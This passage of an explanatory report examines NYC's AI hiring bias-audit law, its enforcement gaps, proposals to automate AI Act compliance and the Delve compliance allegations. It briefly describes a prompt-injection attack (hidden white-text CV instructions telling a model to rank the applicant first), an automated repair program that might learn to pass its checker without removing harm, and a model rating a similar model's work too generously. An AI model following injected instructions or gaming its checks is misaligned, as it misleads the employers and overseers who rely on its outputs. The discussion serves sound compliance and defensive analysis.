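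Real records can mislead too, because an auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose a small employer selects 50 of 100 men but only 25 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. A larger one selects 300 of 1,000 men and 330 of 1,000 women. Together they select 350 of 1,100 men and 355 of 1,100 women, so the combined audit shows women being selected at a slightly higher rate. The small employer could publish that result as its own audit, as long as it had contributed its data.

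Gerchick and colleagues found that different employers had posted audits with results that seemed to come from the same analysis. Most of these audits were for tools made by HireVue. The rules may well have allowed this, but an applicant reading one of these audits couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer she was applying to.

Auditors could interpret even the formula in different ways. More than half the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the most selected one. The choice of comparison group can change the result. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 45%, the last has a ratio of 0.75 against the first but 0.9 against the second.

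In the audits of a plagiarism detector, "selection" meant being flagged for plagiarism, which applicants don't want. Under the law's formula, the group flagged most often gets a ratio of 1.0, the best possible score. Gerchick and colleagues left such tools out of their analysis of ratios.

Some companies nevertheless described their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor said its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but as far as the researchers could tell, the public version of the audit didn't include the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools even when most applicants' details were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed one.

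### What state auditors found, and what changed in 2026

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised complaint handling and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the state's auditors made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, staff misdirected 75% of them.

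A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives more detailed figures from the review. DCWP checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. DCWP had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. These figures are second-hand and the violations are only possible ones, but the gap suggests that the city was missing problems it could have found.

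The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. An applicant who never receives a notice may not know that software assessed her, so she has no reason to complain. Enforcement that relies on complaints works worst against employers that disclose nothing. Wright and colleagues note that the law also gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively.

DCWP promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI conducts bias audits under the law, so stricter enforcement would probably bring it business. DCWP also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the FTC. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale told clients in November that it expects more aggressive enforcement, and it described increases in the agency's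 funding and staff. The advice covers the agency's work in general, so it doesn't show that hiring audits have improved.

The City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. DCWP's public page on Local Law 144, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists no amendment to the law or its rule, so better enforcement could produce many more audits that still measure bias at the median.

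### Separating the four losses

The law loses information at four points, and more inspections would fix only some of them. The proposals in the table come from the researchers and auditors who studied the law.

| Source of the loss | What the public doesn't learn | Proposed change | Would more inspections help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Results for tools that employers consider outside the law | Cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses it (Wright and colleagues) | Partly, if inspectors can see how recruiters use the scores |
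| Metric | Bias at the employer's real cut-off | Measure differences across the whole range of scores (Gerchick and colleagues) | No |
| Data | Results for people of unknown race or sex, and for each employer | Report how unknown applicants fared (Gerchick and colleagues); use New York data from the past year (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino) | Only where auditors broke the existing rules |
| Enforcement | Audits that employers should have published | Make employers register an audit with the city before using a tool (Gerchick and colleagues) | Yes |

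The law's scope probably needs attention first, because a better metric doesn't help applicants whose employer decides that the law doesn't apply. Registration would help only if the city also reduced employers' discretion over whether the law applies. Otherwise, an employer could still say it had nothing to register.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also want regulators themselves to run a small random sample of the audited tools. Auditors mostly have to trust the data they receive from the companies they audit, and only this change would address that.

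Wright and colleagues suggest a better law could set a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. This would give employers a clear target and stop them from publishing a very low ratio and carrying on as before. But small employers could fail by chance, as the example with 20 men and 20 women shows. Others might adjust their software until it barely passed. A minimum based on the median would also allow the shortlist with 16 men and four women.

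Local Law 144 may already have changed some employers' behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Whether its applicants there benefited depends on how fairly its recruiters choose without the software, and the law doesn't require an audit of recruiters' decisions.

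## Whether automating compliance helps

Software could calculate every ratio in a New York bias audit in seconds, but it couldn't make an employer publish the result. Companies already sell tools that sort AI systems into the AI Act's risk levels, draft technical files, collect evidence and block a release when a test fails. These tools could free engineers to work on reducing harm, but they could also let a company produce a full set of documents without anyone thinking about harm.

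### Which costs fall

The American law professor Paul Ohm (2025) predicts in *Toward Compliance Zero* that AI will bring the cost of complying with most regulation close to zero. Language models can already summarise a law as long as a novel and draft the assessments and disclosures it requires. If costs fell as Ohm predicts, a start-up could afford help that only large companies can buy now.

But Ohm counts only paperwork and expert interpretation as compliance costs, not the cost of changing a product. Software might write the CV company's report on applicants with foreign degrees for a few euros, while rebuilding the ranking model to treat them fairly could still take months. Cheaper reports would leave more money for that work, but they would also make it more tempting to stop at the report, especially if nobody outside the company checks the model.

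O'Keefe and Frazier are more cautious in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI. They cite an estimate that the average American firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. They expect AI agents to take over many of these tasks and much of the safety work that AI laws might require, such as testing other AI systems and monitoring for incidents. But agents couldn't guard a data centre, replace tests that need human attackers or shorten a compulsory six-month wait.

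Automation could also weaken the economic case for detailed rules. In the earlier example based on Kaplow's analysis, a decision cost €2,700 under a broad duty and €200 under a detailed rule, so the rule paid for itself after 200 decisions. If software cut the first figure to €300, the rule would need many more:

break-even point = €500,000 ÷ (€300 − €200) = 5,000 decisions

The case for automating compliance assumes that the software interprets the duty correctly and gives similar companies similar answers. Ohm expects ambiguous rules to be hard to automate, which is a problem for a law that relies on words like "appropriate".

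### Laws that wait for the software

O'Keefe and Frazier usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they jointly propose "automatability triggers". A law with such a trigger would take effect only once software could do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a ban on exporting certain AI models without permission, namely those that would help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. The ban would start a month after the US commerce secretary found a tool that:

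- wrongly includes at most 1% of the models outside the law, and misses at most 1% of those it covers;
- costs no more than $10,000 per model, on fair terms for every firm;
- summarises its analysis so that a person can review it.

The figures are placeholders, but they show why the review matters. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, and the law covers ten of them. A tool with the highest permitted error rates would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about ten of the other 990. Roughly half the flagged models would then be harmless. The 1% miss rate applies only to models like those in the tool's trials. A developer who wanted to escape the law could keep adjusting a model and paying for new evaluations until it passed.

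The proposal's main weakness is timing, as O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge. If a dangerous capability arrives before the tool that can detect it cheaply, the law will not apply when people need it. The EU also postponed its high-risk duties because companies lacked the means to comply, but it set new dates that don't depend on the standards being ready.

O'Keefe and Frazier would also consider rewarding companies that use an approved tool properly, for example with fewer inspections or a presumption that they complied. Companies that gave the tool false information would lose these benefits. But to find them, a regulator would have to examine some of the AI systems directly, because the tool could still report that they had complied.

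### An inspector and a mechanic

Speed is the main argument of Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*. They cite an estimate that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, but they think manual compliance would fail even if it were free. By the time a human assessor finishes, the system may have changed. They propose a continuous loop instead:

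1. A program called the Inspector examines the system's data, models, code and logs. If it finds a violation, it reports the faulty part and the legal provision.
2. A second program, the Mechanic, tries to repair the fault, for instance by cleaning the data and retraining the model.
3. The Inspector checks the repaired system, and the two repeat the process until it finds no violation.
4. If they can't fix the problem, the loop may pause the AI system.

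This is a blueprint for research, not a working product. Existing automated inspection tools check only some of the material, such as documents or test results.

The loop could also automate the failure that Goodhart's law describes. The Mechanic stops when its work passes the Inspector's check, so it may learn to pass the check without removing the harm.

Marino and Lane regard wrongly declaring a system compliant as an especially serious error. They suggest measuring how often it happens with a collection of complete AI systems, some compliant and some not, that human experts have labelled. The experts would first have to agree on what counts as compliant, and Marino and Lane concede that genuine ambiguity in the law would threaten the whole approach.

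The paper's most useful suggestion may be to have the developer run the Mechanic and an auditor or regulator run the Inspector, so that the developer no longer assesses its own compliance. However, an outside Inspector might have less access to the system and give the Mechanic a vaguer diagnosis.

### One automatic release check

*Governance-as-Code* contains 43 checks that software can mark as pass or fail. One deals with the "appropriate" robustness that Article 15 requires. Suppose the CV company's product uses a language model, and an applicant hides an instruction in white text telling the model to rank her first. Paul and Nandy would have the company set a pass mark for resisting such attacks:

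pass mark = the higher of (a) a minimum floor and (b) the level claimed in the technical documentation − the largest drop the company will tolerate

The pass mark is 93%, given an invented floor of 90%, a claimed level of 96% and a tolerated drop of three percentage points. The table shows the steps of the check, from the law to the stored record.

| Stage | What happens | What people decided in advance |
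|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Article 15 asks for appropriate robustness | That resisting hidden instructions is a good measure of it |
| Acceptance test | The software resists the instructions in 184 of 200 CVs, or 92% | Which attacks to include, and what counts as resisting |
| Release gate | 92% is below 93%, so the pipeline blocks the release | The floor, the claimed level and the tolerated drop |
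| Stored evidence | The pipeline saves the result, the three figures and their sources under Article 15 | What an auditor will need to see |

If the company had claimed only 92% in its documentation, the pass mark would have been 90% and the same software would have passed. A lower claim therefore makes the test easier, until the pass mark reaches the floor. Paul and Nandy suggest basing the floor on a published benchmark, or on a harmonised standard when one exists.

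Another of their checks would catch the problem with the credit-advice chatbot, whose answers got worse after its operator updated the documents it consulted. The software computes a digital fingerprint of the documents and compares it with the one from the last assessment. If the two differ, it triggers a new assessment, even if the model hasn't changed.

Paul and Nandy tried the framework on two companies' systems. For a chatbot that gave 12,000 answers a day, it found the same eight problems as a manual audit and cut the labour from 72 hours to 18. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures it had flagged, so most of the saving came from automating the collection of evidence. For the second system, which generated marketing text, it also matched all four of the manual audit's findings. These matches are encouraging, but they can't reveal problems that both methods missed.

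One of the eight problems shows how much judgement can go into applying a numerical target. The chatbot's operator reviewed 50 of the 12,000 daily answers, which the framework flagged as far too few to detect a "5% quality deviation at 95% confidence". If 5% of answers are bad, a reviewer needs to read 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad answer, only nine more than the operator read. Estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points would take about 370. Someone has to choose between these calculations before the software can apply either.

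Paul and Nandy acknowledge several gaps:

- They tested only two systems, and what counts as a failure depends on their own reading of the Act.
- The robustness result is only as good as the set of attacks.
- Their eight measures of bias in generated text, such as how strongly the system recommends something, will miss other kinds.
- The framework doesn't cover company-wide duties such as quality management, and assumes that somebody has already worked out the system's risk level.

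### What compliance checkers cover

Many free tools help users work out an AI system's risk level. Tao and colleagues tested 12 compliance checkers for the AI Act, most of them online questionnaires, with six scenarios, including a CV-screening system, a spam filter and emotion recognition at work.

| Part of the Act | Checkers that covered it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices; high-risk classification (Articles 5 and 6) | 10 each |
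| Risk management, data, documentation, transparency to deployers, human oversight (Articles 9, 10, 11, 13 and 14) | 5 each |
| Record-keeping; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Articles 12 and 15) | 4 each |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights; registration (Articles 27 and 49) | 3 each |

A tool designed only to classify a system is finished once it returns "high-risk", but most of the CV company's work starts there. None of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covered any of Articles 9 to 15. The tools that did were mainly chatbots and programs that analyse documents or test results, such as COMPL-AI.

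Tao and colleagues then collected 48 reports, one from each of eight questionnaires for each scenario, and measured their wording in two ways. The first measure, the share of sentences with at least one hedging word such as "may", averaged 0.650, compared with roughly 0.13 to 0.23 in the mostly scientific texts they cite for comparison. Hedging can be appropriate, since a legal answer often depends on facts the tool doesn't have. The measure is also crude for short reports. One checker's reports averaged 3.3 sentences, so a single "may" could change a score by almost a third.

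The second measure, loss of specificity, is the share of sentences with words such as "must" or "need" that don't tell the user to take a particular step. "You need to follow these transparency obligations" counts as a loss, while advice to limit the system to other uses doesn't. The average was 0.840, but it fell to 0.326 when the researchers also counted statements of legal duties as actionable. The reports therefore named duties much more often than they explained how to meet them. Neither measure shows whether the advice was correct.

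The researchers saw no checker that tested whether a user's answers made sense before reaching a conclusion, so a company could leave out an awkward fact and get a lower risk level. A checker built on ChatGPT wrongly classified one system as prohibited when the checker ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk with the newer GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot dropped a wrong answer after the user objected, but a more determined user might talk a chatbot out of a correct answer. Only two of the 12 checkers used AI, so the study provides little evidence of how well a carefully built AI checker could work.

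### Requirements from a system's own documents

TERE4AI, an open-source tool, is meant to give more specific help. An AI model reads a system's documentation and proposes facts about the system, each with a supporting quotation. A person can correct these facts before a fixed script decides the risk level. The model then writes requirements that cite the relevant parts of the Act, and a model from another company checks them.

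*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool on a CV-ranking program and a medical imaging program. The tool produced 250 requirements, too many for the study's experts to review. Five specialists in AI ethics rated a sample of 37, and a majority gave all 37 high marks for correctness and completeness.

This is a promising result for a first draft, but the specialists weren't lawyers, and they compared each requirement only with the parts of the Act it cited, so a missing requirement couldn't lower the score. For the CV program, the tool left 38 of the 44 facts it looks for unknown, and it never reads a system's code. If the CV company's documents don't describe how the software treats foreign degrees, the tool can't detect the problem from them.

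The researchers also had the checking model rate the same 37 requirements. It agreed with the majority on correctness and completeness every time. But the experts had found almost nothing wrong, so a program that approved everything would have agreed just as often, and the trial couldn't show whether the model would catch a bad requirement.

### The Delve allegations

The most serious worry about automated compliance is that a company might buy the evidence without doing the work. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, of letting its customers do this. One of Delve's main products helps companies obtain a SOC 2 report, in which a company describes its security controls and an independent accountant tests them. Customers often ask for one before they trust a supplier with their data.

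DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, who claims to have worked for one of its customers, analysed a set of leaked reports and alleged that:

- 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained the same sentence about scanning devices;
- some drafts already included the auditor's tests and conclusions, although the customer hadn't yet described its systems;
- all 259 reports that tested controls over a period stated that no customer had left and no key role had changed significantly;
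- Delve supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened.

Delve denies wrongdoing. Its chief executive told customers that the claims were false and their reports were valid, and described the leaked documents as drafts. According to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*, the company attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that the founders called the accusations "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" in a video on 3 April.

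Templates could easily explain a shared sentence, but they explain identical findings less well. If each of the 259 companies had an independent 5% chance of a significant change in a key role during its audit period, the chance that none had such a change would be 0.95 to the power of 259, or less than one in 500,000. However, a draft may contain provisional conclusions that an auditor later corrects. An investigator would need the final reports and the auditors' own records of their tests to settle the matter.

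The start-up investor Y Combinator has since "parted ways" with Delve, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting and says the company's chief operating officer confirmed the split. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action, but this claim needs checking against court records. Neither a lawsuit nor an investor's departure would prove the allegations. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the certifications may be liable if the certifications are flawed.

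Even if every allegation is true, the case is weak evidence about what AI can do, because DeepDelver describes a product with hardly any AI in it. It is better evidence about what people will accept. The writer admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, and says that many large customers never looked at the resulting report.

### When automation would reduce risk

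Automation is most likely to help when the evidence comes from the system people are using. The CV company's software could report every week how many suitable applicants with foreign degrees reach the shortlist, using a sample that recruiters have judged separately. A policy document or a screenshot from March can't show that. Continuous records would also make it harder to comply only on the day of the audit, provided the company can't edit them afterwards. Evidence from outside suppliers is harder to check, and Marino and Lane describe doing so remotely as an unsolved problem.

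The checker should also be independent of whoever profits when the system passes. TERE4AI's developers used models from two companies partly because an AI model may rate a similar model's work too generously. That is sensible, but the person running both models may still want a particular answer. An auditor chosen by a regulator or customer who can examine the system directly would be a stronger safeguard.

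Finally, companies should pay someone to look for ways to cheat their tests. The CV company could hire a tester and offer a bonus for building a version that marks down foreign degrees and still passes every check. Engineers would learn from each success which test to fix. In Paul and Nandy's trial, automation saved 54 hours on a single audit, and a company could use some of the time saved for this testing.
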